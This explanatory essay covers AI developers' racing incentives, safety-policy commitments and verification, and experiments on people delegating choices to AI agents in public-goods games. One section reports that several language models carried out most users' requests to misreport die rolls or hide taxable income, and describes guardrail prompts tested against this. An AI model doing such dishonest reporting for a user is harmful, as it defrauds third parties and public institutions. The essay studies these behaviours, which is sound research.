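| Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has contained the risk | Match or exceed their overall precautions, delaying if necessary |
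| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

"Highly capable" here means that AI could replace all of the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or had roughly doubled the pace of progress by doing AI research.

The second promise suits an assurance game. If every developer made it and could see that the others were being careful, none would have a reason to be the first to become careless. But the promise no longer binds Anthropic if even one competitor is careless, and Anthropic judges whether the conditions hold. Neither promise to delay covers a close race against a careless rival, the situation in which developers in the race model have the strongest reason to cut corners. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too.

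The policy also allows Anthropic to justify going ahead partly by arguing that competitors' models would pose much of the same risk anyway. If the decision relies heavily on this argument, the board and the trust that oversees the company must approve it. Anthropic must also report what it has done to encourage regulation.

Each developer can correctly argue that stopping alone would leave most of the danger in place, but if they all continue for that reason, all of the danger remains. Suppose five developers each create an independent 5% chance of disaster. The total risk is about 23%. If one developer stops, the risk falls only to about 19%, but if all five stop, they remove it entirely.

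Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the change weakens the case for anyone else to make a firm commitment. This is a real loss, because a promise that other companies might copy has value beyond the risk it directly prevents.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also remain more protective than the other developer. That last condition limits how far the clause could lower standards, because two companies that both followed it couldn't keep undercutting each other. Fortune (2025) reported that critics nevertheless singled out the clause.

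OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026. In September it gave Astra its first "Critical" rating for cybersecurity, which requires stronger safeguards (OpenAI's *Path to Astra*). It later argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*).

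Google DeepMind expressed a similar reservation in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would do little for society unless all relevant developers adopted them. It said its own adoption might depend on whether others did the same.

### Offers to slow down together

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 of them have signed. They argue that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research.

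Company leaders went further on 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development. Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all endorsed its direction within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, people would know they were really seeking regulations that favoured them.

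Sacks's test is too simple. A company in a prisoner's dilemma can sincerely want a rule that binds everyone while refusing to follow it alone, just as a selfish person might vote for a tax they wouldn't pay voluntarily. But a company that wants to handicap smaller rivals would ask for the same rule, so asking is weak evidence of good intentions. Steps that a company takes alone and to its own disadvantage, such as OpenAI's pause in August, are better evidence.

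Support for a slowdown is also not universal. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, opposed the July statement on the day OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed it, although Meta's chief scientist had signed it (Huxiu's *Over a thousand AI workers petition the US government* (2026)). An agreement that requires every leading developer to take part would fail if Meta stayed out.

Even willing companies have to agree on what "slower" means. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reports that Altman took employees through three proposals the industry had discussed, and predicts that developers will find it hard to agree. Anthropic revised its definition of automated AI research in April 2026 and again in July, and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". If one company struggles to define when it should become more careful, several rivals will find it even harder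 to agree on a shared definition.

### What inspectors would have to see

Developers who promise to pause if others do need some way to tell whether the others have paused. Large data centres are hard to hide, and inspectors could count chips or measure electricity use. But the same chips can be used to train a new model or answer customers' questions, so inspectors would also need access to records of how the chips were used. A limit on the speed of research would be harder to check, because a few people with a modest amount of computing might be able to develop a better training method.

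Outside evaluators who work within the companies could see much of this. In his September essay, Amodei promised to give them offices, access badges and company laptops, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same (ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026)). In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had received access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI described its agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These groups publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

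These arrangements help most in an assurance game, where each company would be careful if it could trust the others to be careful too. METR now works inside two of the main rivals and could become a source both trust. But a company that invited evaluators in can presumably end the arrangement, and rivals learn only what the evaluators are allowed to publish.

The race model also suggests that evaluators should be careful about what they reveal. Evidence that a rival is taking precautions can reassure a developer, while news that the rival is close in capability may lead it to cut its own precautions. An evaluator could try to confirm the precautions without revealing how capable the model is, but the two are hard to separate because more dangerous models need stronger safeguards.

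### Do courts and customers already reward caution?

Some safety work pays for itself. A bank won't buy a model that leaks its data, and a company that causes damage may have to pay for it. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. OpenAI's tighter security after the break-in might therefore benefit the company as well as the public.

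In the table for two teams, a fairly small penalty would be enough to make full precautions the better choice. When e is 1, cutting precautions gains a team about 4 points if its rival is careful and 8 if the rival also cuts. If a team that cuts would lose more than 8 points through lawsuits and lost customers, it does better to take full precautions whatever its rival does.

Liability works well for harms that a company can afford to pay for. A developer worth £100 billion has a strong reason to prevent a £20 billion accident if it expects to pay the full cost, but it cannot pay for £10 trillion of harm. In the example at the start of this section, the developer already counted the loss of its entire value and still preferred not to delay, so greater liability after the disaster would not change its decision. Compulsory insurance or fines for inadequate precautions could help, because the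 developer would pay the premiums or fines before anything went wrong.

Customers also have more reason to care about their own safety than about strangers'. A drug company may value a model that makes fewer mistakes in its laboratory, but gains little from safeguards that stop someone else from using the model to build a weapon. Concern for their reputation gives developers a reason to reduce more of these risks, provided outsiders can tell careful developers from careless ones before a disaster.

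### Rules that apply to everyone

A law can bind developers that would not join a voluntary safety standard. The EU's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Those with the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Meta refused to sign the voluntary code that explains how to comply, but it is still bound by the Act. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue.

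California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach. The fines are much smaller than the EU's. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for a breach, which is trivial if a month's delay would cost the developer $1 billion.

California's law also leaves much of a framework's content to the company. The law can stop a developer from quietly breaking its own rules, but it does less to prevent weak ones. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how it meets the Californian and European requirements, while its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond them. Anthropic also addresses legal requirements in separate documents. The promises that matter most in a race may therefore remain voluntary.

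Even so, GovAI notes that the companies' frameworks were a foundation for all three laws. One developer's caution can do more good than the race model implies if legislators learn from it what they can reasonably demand of every developer.

### The United States and China

No legislature can bind both American and Chinese developers. Amodei argued in September that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over China allows, because Chinese projects would otherwise overtake them. His argument resembles the race model, in which the leader's safety depends on how far it is ahead of the second team.

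On 6 December, Anthropic's CEO rejected a pause in AI development by the United States alone. He put the chance of China joining a global pause at "very low", but added that "we should try" (AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026)). He would support only a pause that others could verify, according to Betz's *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (2026).

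After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should stay under human control (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

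Neither government can expect the other to pause development alone, just as neither of Hume's two neighbours could expect the other to drain their meadow alone. Each government can also threaten to resume development if the other cheats, and the threat is believable because a government that thought it was falling behind would want to resume anyway.

What the two teams could agree on depends on how each views the other's success. If both see the other's success as half as bad as a disaster, as in the right-hand column of the two-team table, they mainly need reassurance that the other won't cheat. If either team sees the other's success as just as bad as a disaster, it will want to cheat even if it trusts the other team.

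ABC News reports that Amodei ranked possible agreements by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder, and a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves would be harder still. Amodei argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage. It would also make cheating easier to deter. The threat to resume faster development works only if inspectors notice a violation before it produces a decisive lead, and slower progress gives them more time.

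## Experiments on people who delegate to machines

Economic models of free riding usually assume that people give their agents selfish instructions. People may instead want a better outcome for their group, or may want to free ride but dislike saying so. Several experiments have looked at what people tell machines to do when the result affects others.

In 2019, Celso de Melo, Stacy Marsella and Jonathan Gratch studied a game about self-driving cars in which individual and group interests conflicted. *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* reports that people cooperated more when they programmed their cars than when they drove themselves. The experiments had 1,225 volunteers, according to USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019). Gratch says in the U.S. Army's *Pre-programming autonomous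 machines promotes selfless decision-making* that the team had expected the opposite, based on earlier work on human intermediaries. The researchers' explanation is that people who program a car in advance pay less attention to the small, immediate rewards of selfishness.

### The collective-risk dilemma

In a collective-risk dilemma, a group must jointly reach a target or risk losing what its members have kept. Researchers first used the game in 2008 to simulate efforts to prevent dangerous climate change.

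In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022), Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues used a game played in groups of six. Each player starts with 40 units and gives 0, 2 or 4 of them to a common account in each of ten rounds. If the account reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it doesn't, there is a 90% chance that everyone loses what they have left. If all six give 2 in every round, they reach the target exactly and keep 20 each.

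| Total from the other five | What you must add | You keep if you add it | You keep on average if you give nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 40 | 0 | 4 |
| 100 | 20 | 20 | 4 |
| 110 | 10 | 30 | 4 |
| 120 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

A selfish player's advocate should therefore give 20 if it expects the others to give 100. If it expects them to give 120, it should give nothing, because the group will succeed anyway. It should also give nothing if it expects them to give 80, because filling the gap would use up everything the player has.

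Giving can benefit the giver here, unlike in the thousand-person fund, where each pound given returns only a penny to the giver. Groups fail mainly because their members misjudge one another, wait too long or stop giving when someone else does. When people played for themselves, members of the groups that failed began to make zero contributions more often between the fourth and sixth rounds.

### Choosing an agent before the game

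Fernández Domingos and colleagues compared people who played for themselves with people who had to choose an agent before the first round and could not change it afterwards. Some chose from five ready-made agents, labelled only with letters. Three of these gave a fixed 0, 2 or 4 in every round. The "compensator" gave only if the other five players had given a total of 10 or less in the previous round, and the "reciprocal" agent gave only if they had given 10 or more. Others customised an agent by setting its first contribution, a threshold, and its response when the other five gave more than, less than or exactly that amount.

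| Who played | Groups | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| People | 12 | 66.7% |
| Agents that people chose | 15 | 87% |
| Agents that people customised | 8 | 87.5% |
| Three people and three agents | 16 | 68.8% |

Few people used their agents to free ride. Only 8% of the customised agents never gave anything, while 31% always gave 2 and 41% gave more when the others gave less.

These samples are too small to show that delegation made groups more successful. Eight of the 12 groups of people succeeded, compared with 13 of the 15 groups with ready-made agents. If delegation had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 36% of the time. Pooling the groups that used either kind of delegation lowers that probability to about 20%.

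Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that delegation works as a commitment device, which keeps people to a plan they might later be tempted to abandon. Suppose four players give 2 in every round, one gives 4 and one gives nothing. The group reaches 120 exactly, but the player who gives 4 has nothing left, while the one who gives nothing keeps 40. If the player giving 4 were making each decision themselves, they would probably notice this by the third round and stop giving 4, and the group would fail. The group would succeed if that player had already handed the decision to an agent.

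The machine itself may have little effect on how fairly people behave. Fernández Domingos and colleagues describe an earlier bargaining experiment by de Melo, in which people behaved more fairly when they programmed an agent. They were just as fair when they wrote down in advance what they would do in every situation, with no mention of an agent.

The main disadvantage of commitment, as the same example shows, is that generous people can't react when others take advantage of them. In the experiment, payoffs varied more when people delegated, and most participants said they would rather play for themselves next time. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* that this inequality may explain the participants' reluctance to delegate again.

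In mixed groups, people also tended to blame the agents. After a failure, 80% of the human players believed that people had contributed more than the agents, although the agents had given slightly more.

### A larger experiment with different results

*Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger version run online with 460 people in 115 groups of four. Each player again started with 40 units and had ten rounds, but the group's target was 80 and the risk of losing everything after a failure was 50%. This makes failure much less of a threat, because a player who gives a fair share of 20 keeps 20 if the group succeeds, while a player in a group that gives nothing has an even chance of keeping 40, which also averages 20.

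Some groups could give 0, 2 or 4 in each round, while others could also give 1 or 3. With three options, groups that delegated gave significantly more than groups that played for themselves. Their accounts held 91.78 on average, well above the target, but they reached it about as often as the groups that played for themselves. With five options, delegating did not significantly change how much groups gave, but only about half of the delegating groups reached the target, compared with 91% of those playing for themselves.

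Across both versions, 42 of 71 delegating groups (59%) succeeded in the first game, compared with 37 of 44 groups of people (84%). This is stronger evidence against delegation than the 2022 experiment provided for it.

Delegating groups had trouble reaching the target of 80 because their totals varied much more than those of groups whose members played for themselves. People who play for themselves can see how much is in the account and adjust, so most of their groups finished close to 80. A group whose total is equally likely to be above or below 80 fails half the time, even if it gives the right amount on average. Aiming higher reduces that risk but costs members money. If totals had a standard deviation of 15, a group would have to aim for about 99 to succeed nine times in ten, so each member would give almost 5 units more than the target required.

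The agents were also harder to program than those of 2022. People had to choose a first contribution, a response to each amount the others might give, a total at which the agent would change its strategy, and a second set of responses. They had to choose 8 settings when there were three options and 12 when there were five. If people made a mistake in 5% of settings, only 54% of agents with 12 settings would have no mistakes. The agents of 2022 automatically stopped giving once their group reached the target, but people in the later experiment had to program this themselves.

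Terrucha and colleagues offer other explanations for the difference between the two experiments, including the smaller groups and lower risk. They also suggest that having five options helped people who played for themselves, because a selfish player could give 1 instead of nothing, which was less likely to provoke the others.

### Recovering from a failure

After the first game, Terrucha and colleagues had participants play an unannounced second game in the same groups. People who had delegated could see how everyone else had programmed their agents and could change their own. The average change in contributions from the first game was much higher among people whose groups had failed than among those whose groups had succeeded. With three options, the average total fell to 79.85, almost exactly the target.

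Groups that had played for themselves and failed were more likely to give up. Only seven groups that played for themselves failed the first time, so the comparison is weak, but it fits the idea that people react more angrily to a choice they have just watched someone make. A low contribution from an agent can also look like a programming mistake.

Delegation may still be worthwhile if people make many mistakes while playing. *Committing to the wrong artificial delegate in a collective-risk dilemma* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model of the six-player game to compare mistakes in programming or choosing an agent with mistakes made while playing directly. A person playing directly may choose the wrong amount in any round, but a mistake in an agent's program has no effect if it applies only to a situation that never arises, such as the others all giving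 4. In the model, programming an agent leads to more successes than playing directly if the error rate is below about 16%, and choosing a ready-made agent does so below about 45%.

AI advocates would be much more precise than the simple programs in these experiments. They could track the account, notice that the group was 6 units short and agree on who should contribute them. But an advocate that can change its contribution in every round can also wait for others to contribute, so this flexibility could bring back the problem that commitment was meant to solve. A principal could get the benefits of both commitment and flexibility by promising at least 20 units over the whole game and letting the advocate choose when to contribute them.

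### Cheating through a machine

People can also use an agent to avoid thinking about what they are asking for. Fernández Domingos and colleagues describe an experiment in which people hired others to decide how much to give away, and tended to choose those who would give the least. People who gain from a selfish decision can then feel less responsible for it.

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the way people instruct a machine affects how much they cheat. Participants saw the results of ten die rolls and earned one US cent for each point reported. The real rolls added up to 35, so reporting a six every time would earn an extra 25 cents. Some people reported the rolls themselves, while others told a machine how to report them.

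| Who reported | What people had to choose | Participants who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Each number to report | 95% |
| A machine following rules | The number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A machine learning from examples | One of three sets of honest or dishonest reports | About 50% |
| A machine with a goal | A setting on a dial from accuracy to profit | About 15% |

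The results were almost the same whether people had to use the machine or could choose to. Köbis and colleagues argue that people find it morally easier to cheat through vague instructions. They can turn a dial towards profit and leave the method to the machine, whereas writing a rule to report a one as a six requires them to spell out the lie.

The 15% figure probably exaggerates the effect of setting a goal. The dial had seven settings and only one counted as honest, so people who turned it at random would have appeared honest 14% of the time. The comparison between self-reporting and exact rules doesn't have this problem, and honesty was still about 20 percentage points lower with exact rules. The researchers had not expected such a large drop.

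### Who carries out a dishonest request

Köbis and colleagues also had people write instructions in ordinary language for both human agents and AI models. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, according to the people who wrote them. People did not ask machines to cheat significantly more often than they asked humans.

The machine agents were much more likely than the human agents to cheat when asked. In the die-roll task, Llama 3.3 carried out 79% of the requests for full cheating, while GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98%. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of such requests in this task and a second one about tax, even though refusing cost them money.

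In the tax task, people earned money for sorting numbers and had to declare their income, and 35% of what they declared went to the Red Cross. This task is closer to free riding on a public good, because hiding income left less for the charity. The models carried out about 60% of requests to declare nothing. People also intended machine agents to declare a slightly smaller share of the income (82.9%) than human agents (85.0%).

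The researchers tried to prevent cheating by adding a message, called a guardrail, either to the model's background instructions or to the end of the user's request. They tested three kinds: a general reminder about fairness and integrity, a statement that false reports were dishonest, and an explicit prohibition of false reports. In the die-roll task, GPT-4 usually stopped cheating whichever message it received. The three newer models usually stopped only when the explicit prohibition came at the end of the request. Such prohibitions are hard to use widely because someone would have to foresee each kind of cheating and write a rule against it.

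These models are several generations old, and current ones may refuse dishonest requests more often. But a loyal advocate, by definition, would carry out such a request if its principal wanted it to. A human accountant who refuses to hide a client's income is disloyal in this sense, but the refusal benefits public finances. If loyal AI agents replaced such accountants, tax authorities would have to rely more on their own checks. Widespread cheating would weaken taxation as a remedy for free riding.

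### When other people may use AI

AI can also affect people who don't use it. In *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, Atella-Suri and Kube (2026) studied a public goods game in which four people each had 20 tokens. Each token given returned 0.4 to each of the four, so the group received 1.6 in total but the giver lost 0.6. The group played only once, and no one saw the others' choices before choosing.

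The main comparison was between two groups of about 80 people who were not allowed to use AI. Those who knew that nobody else could use it gave 9.53 tokens on average. Those who knew that others might use it gave 7.39, or 22% less. The evidence for this difference is fairly weak, since chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in the predicted direction about 4% of the time.

People did not seem to have become fundamentally more selfish. In both groups, 12% or 13% gave nothing no matter what the others did, and most people were willing to give more if others gave more. But those who thought others might use AI felt less close to them and believed they would consider a lower contribution appropriate.

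Their suspicion was partly justified. Atella-Suri and Kube asked two models for advice on the game 100 times each. ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended giving nothing in 95 cases, while Gemini 3 Fast recommended giving nothing in 43 and everything in 54. A person who knew only that someone else might consult AI could not tell which advice that other person would get.

Suspicion also reduced effort in a second game, in which selfish players had good reason to cooperate if they trusted the others. Each person chose how many of 20 hours to spend on a shared project, and the result depended on the lowest number anyone chose. People who thought others might use AI chose 10.4 hours on average, compared with 12.6 when nobody could use it. Atella-Suri and Kube had expected AI to increase effort by helping people see that they would all gain from working more.

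Participants may also have resented being denied a tool that others were allowed to use. That would matter less if everyone had an advocate.

Experience could also reduce suspicion. *Normative Equivalence in human–AI Cooperation* (2026) finds that cooperation in mixed groups depends on how members behave rather than on whether they are human or AI. People often cooperate less with machines than with other people, but *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* reports that AI agents can close this gap by acting fairly, though not by acting selfishly or altruistically.

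### Detailed plans and vague goals

A plan made in advance is most useful when people might otherwise react badly to one another. In the collective-risk dilemma, it can stop a player from responding to one member's low contribution in a way that ruins the group's chances. A plan had no such benefit in the die-roll task, where nobody could provoke anyone else. Reporting a higher number in that task also always paid more, while a player who gave too little in the collective-risk dilemma could lose everything they had kept.

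The form of the instruction matters for loyal advocates because few users will write a table of contributions. Most would probably ask their agent to look after their interests, which is more like turning the dial than writing a rule. In the thousand-person fund, an advocate told to do this might keep its principal's pound without the principal ever deciding to free ride.

A loyal advocate could instead ask its principal whether they would give £1 if at least 900 others did. In Atella-Suri and Kube's public goods game, 73% to 80% of people were willing to give more when others gave more, so many might say yes. Their advocates could then look for an assurance contract or make a conditional promise on their behalf.

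Nobody would want to answer such a question about every public good, but a principal could set a standing rule, such as paying a share of any project that most of their neighbours support. The rule would have to be simple enough to avoid the programming mistakes that Terrucha and colleagues found. It also wouldn't change the minds of people who are content to free ride openly.

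## Agents that ask what would happen if everyone did the same

Tolls, taxes and contracts change what a principal gains by paying for a public good. An agent could instead change how it chooses, by asking what would happen if everyone in the same position chose alike. This is called universalization. In the thousand-person fund, a loyal advocate treats everyone else's choices as fixed, so it keeps its principal's £1. An agent that universalizes compares everyone giving with nobody giving, and it gives because its principal would end up with £10 rather than £1. Universalization needs no court or organiser, but giving leaves the principal 99p worse off than keeping the pound, whatever the others do.

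### Three versions of the rule

*The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people judge an action by asking what would happen if everyone did the same. Participants read about a lake where 20 holidaymakers fish and a new hook becomes available that catches many more fish. Nothing bad happens if fewer than three people use it, but the fish die out if more than seven do. John wants to use the hook and knows that nobody else will, so he would do no harm. When none of the others wanted the hook, 76% of participants thought it was acceptable for John to use it, compared with 44% when all the others wanted it but held back to protect the fish.

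John's use of the hook has the same consequences in both versions, so about a third of participants seem to have judged him by what would happen if everyone did the same. In a later study that varied how many people wanted the hook, 27% changed their answers, mostly when that number became large enough to do harm. Another 55% always thought John could use it.

Levine and colleagues prefer the question "What if everyone felt free to do that?" to "What if everyone did that?" Society would collapse if everyone became a dentist, but that doesn't make dentistry wrong. Most people already feel free to become dentists, and this does no harm because most don't want to.

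The economist John Roemer gave a related idea a mathematical form. Roemer (2010), in *Kantian Equilibrium*, calls a set of contributions a Kantian equilibrium if nobody would want everyone's contribution scaled up or down by the same factor. In the notation of *The Full Pareto Frontier as Kantian Equilibria* (2026), the condition is

Uᵢ(x*) ≥ Uᵢ(a x*) for every a ≥ 0 and every person i,

where x* lists everyone's contributions, a is the factor and Uᵢ measures how well off person i ends up. The name refers to Immanuel Kant, who held that people should act only on principles they could want everyone to follow.

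If everyone in the thousand-person fund gives g pounds, each person ends up with 1 − g + 10g = 1 + 9g pounds. When all give 50p, each has £5.50 and would like everyone to give twice as much. When all give £1, nobody can give more and nobody would want everyone to give less, so this is a Kantian equilibrium. Giving nothing is also a Kantian equilibrium, but only because any multiple of zero is zero. Roemer proved that if each contribution helps everyone else, any Kantian equilibrium in which everybody gives something is Pareto efficient, meaning that no change could make one person better off without making someone else worse off.

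Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed the theory of team reasoning. As Le Pargneux explains in *Contractualist Moral Cognition* (2025), a team reasoner asks "What should we do?" and then works out their own part. The three rules all recommend giving to the fund, but they differ on how a driver should choose between the two roads from suburb to city, where the average trip is shortest if half the drivers take each road.

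| Rule | Question | Result on the two roads |
|---|---|---|
| Universalization | What if everyone felt free to take the narrow road? | Everyone would take it and need 60 minutes, the same as if nobody took it, so the rule gives no guidance |
| Kantian equilibrium | Would anyone want everybody's chance of taking the narrow road scaled up or down? | Not if each driver tosses a coin, which gives an average of about 45 minutes |
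| Team reasoning | Which plan is best for all of us, and what is my part in it? | Half the drivers take each road, for instance by number plate, which gives 45 minutes |

Team reasoning can give people different jobs, but each person needs some way to know which job is theirs. AI agents could settle that by exchanging a few messages.

### Rich and poor principals

If people are identical, agents need only ask what single contribution each person would like everyone to make. People with different preferences generally name different amounts. Roemer (2018) handles this by scaling, but the result then depends on what the agents scale.

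Suppose a rich person has £90 and a poor person has £10. Each person's well-being is the amount they keep multiplied by the size of a shared fund. If they choose separately, the rich person gives £45 and the poor person gives nothing. If each asks what would happen if everyone scaled their contributions by the same factor, each gives half of what they have, and the fund is £50. If they ask the same question about the amounts they keep, the fund should again be £50, but with any division of the other £50, neither person would want everyone to scale up or down.

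| Arrangement | Rich person keeps | Poor person keeps | Fund | Rich person's well-being | Poor person's well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each chooses separately | £45 | £10 | £45 | 2,025 | 450 |
| Kantian equilibrium, scaling contributions | £45 | £5 | £50 | 2,250 | 250 |
| One Kantian equilibrium, scaling what people keep | £40.75 | £9.25 | £50 | 2,037.5 | 462.5 |

In the second row, the poor person gives up half their money to make the fund one ninth larger. *Three Barriers to Kantian Cooperation under Inequality* (2026) uses a similar model to show that the poorer party may prefer no Kantian rule. The third row leaves both people better off than if they chose separately, but the same is true of any division in which the poor person keeps between £9 and £9.50, so they would still have to agree on one.

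*The Scale of Universalization in Multiplicative Kantian Equilibrium* (2026) argues that different descriptions of the same problem can lead to different Kantian outcomes. Two agents could therefore follow the rule and disagree about what it requires. An agent loyal to the rich person would scale contributions, while one loyal to the poor person would scale what people keep.

### When only some agents follow the rule

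If half the people in the thousand-person fund have agents that follow the rule, the followers end up with £5 each and the free riders with £6. The followers are still much better off than if nobody gave. If there are fewer than 100 followers (10%), each gets back less than £1 and would have been better off if nobody had given. An agent that only imagines everyone giving would go on paying at a loss, because it doesn't consider what other people actually do.

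An agent could instead ask what would happen if all the other followers did the same, and give only if there were more than 100 of them. Sugden's version of team reasoning has a similar safeguard, since members do their part only if they have reason to expect the others to do theirs. But the agent would have to recognise other followers. If it gives only after checking their code, and they do the same, this is close to a conditional promise.

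Followers can do better than free riders when they mostly deal with one another. Suppose 500 followers and 500 free riders live in separate towns, each with its own fund that pays every resident 1p for each £1 given. The followers still end up with £5 each, but the free riders have £1 instead of £6. Such sorting helps explain how universalization could have evolved. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025) credits Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull with showing that universalization can be evolutionarily stable, and their argument relies on people being more likely to meet others like themselves.

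### Is an agent that follows the rule still loyal?

Grillo (2026) describes universalization as a duty to do one's part rather than a direct concern for other people's welfare. An altruist would not object to John's hook, since it harms nobody, but someone who universalizes would, because the other holidaymakers want the hook too.

In Roemer's theory, people can care only about their own payoff, but they compare outcomes in which everyone's contribution changes together. A Kantian agent, which reasons this way, is still not loyal to a selfish principal. If Ana's agent gives £1 to the fund, she ends up 99p worse off than if it had kept the pound, whatever the other 999 people do. She could fairly complain that the agent chose as if it controlled a thousand pounds when it controlled only one. *Reference-Point Dependence in Multiplicative Kantian Optimization* (2026) describes a continuing debate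 about whether such reasoning can be rational or must rest on motives other than material gain.

If Ana thinks people should do their part, an agent that gives is loyal, because it serves her interests as she sees them. The agent can't assume she thinks this, since most participants in the study by Levine and colleagues didn't judge John's hook this way. If she doesn't think people should do their part, an agent that gives anyway serves the group at her expense, even if she benefits when other people's agents give.

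### When many agents are copies of one model

Millions of people may use agents built on the same model. If two copies receive the same facts and similar instructions, they will probably make the same choice. An agent's decision to give is then evidence that its copies are giving too, although it doesn't cause them to.

Suppose an agent expects a share p of the other 999 people's agents to give if it gives, and a smaller share q if it doesn't. It expects its principal to end up better off after giving if

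9.99 × (p − q) > 0.99,

which means if p is about ten percentage points higher than q. About a hundred perfect copies among the thousand agents would be enough.

Philosophers disagree about whether an agent should count such evidence. Under evidential decision theory, the best choice is the one that would be the best news about how things will turn out. Under causal decision theory, only the effects of a choice matter. Causal theorists would say that the agent's choice doesn't affect what the other copies do, so keeping the pound is always better by 99p. Evidential theorists would reply that copies that reason this way end up with £1 each, while copies that give end up with £10 each.

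Forethought applies the evidential argument to moral public goods, such as less poverty in distant places. Its essay describes "evidential cooperation in large worlds", in which an agent's choice is evidence of what similar reasoners will choose elsewhere in the universe or in other universes. Suppose Ana values £1 spent on such a good at a thousandth of £1 spent on herself. Giving £1 is worthwhile for her if it is evidence that more than a thousand others will also give £1. If each agent's choice is only 1% correlated with hers, the number needed rises to just over 100,000.

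This removes the temptation to free ride, because an agent that keeps its money must expect similar agents to keep theirs. Even a dictator who controlled all of Earth's resources would have a reason to give. But Forethought notes that the result depends on the agents' decision theories and on how strongly they believe their choices are correlated. Its authors disagree about how large the gains would be. The argument offers little help with local public goods, since nobody in a distant galaxy can reduce traffic in Ana's city.

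Copies on Earth could help with local goods, but their choices may be less closely linked than they seem. One copy's user may have asked for selfish advice while another's wants to help. Small differences in wording can also change what they choose. Centre for Human Progress' *Teaching AI Agents to Cooperate* (2026) cites research in which four frontier models changed a moral judgment in up to 22% of cases when the same considerations came in a different order.

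People could also free ride through their choice of agent. If 999 people used copies of a model that gave for this reason, the remaining person could save 99p by using a different model. The copies' reasoning would not stop this, because one person's choice of model may be weak evidence of what others choose.

### A warning about everyone's catch

*Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which language-model agents share a resource such as a fishery and decide each month how much to take. The researchers tested 15 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. To encourage universalization, they added a sentence to each agent's memory warning that the resource would shrink the next month "if everyone takes more than" a stated amount. Excluding two cases in which the resource already lasted the full period, the warning made the resource last four months longer on average.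 The agents also gained 29 more units in total, and efficiency rose by 24%.

The warning gave the agents the sustainable catch as well as a moral question. If a fish stock doubles each month, five fishers who share 100 tonnes can each take 10 tonnes without shrinking it. Agents that have trouble working this out may overfish by mistake, so the improvement could come as much from being given the answer as from universalization.

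### Models that reason and models that meet themselves

Some reasoning models became free riders in the 2025 experiment *Corrupted by Reasoning*, where better reasoning did not lead to more cooperation. Seven copies of a model played together for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens, and the group shared 1.6 tokens for each one contributed. Agents could join a group that let members reward and punish one another or a group without rewards and punishments.

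| Player | Average gift out of 20 | Share of choices to give 5 or less |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% |
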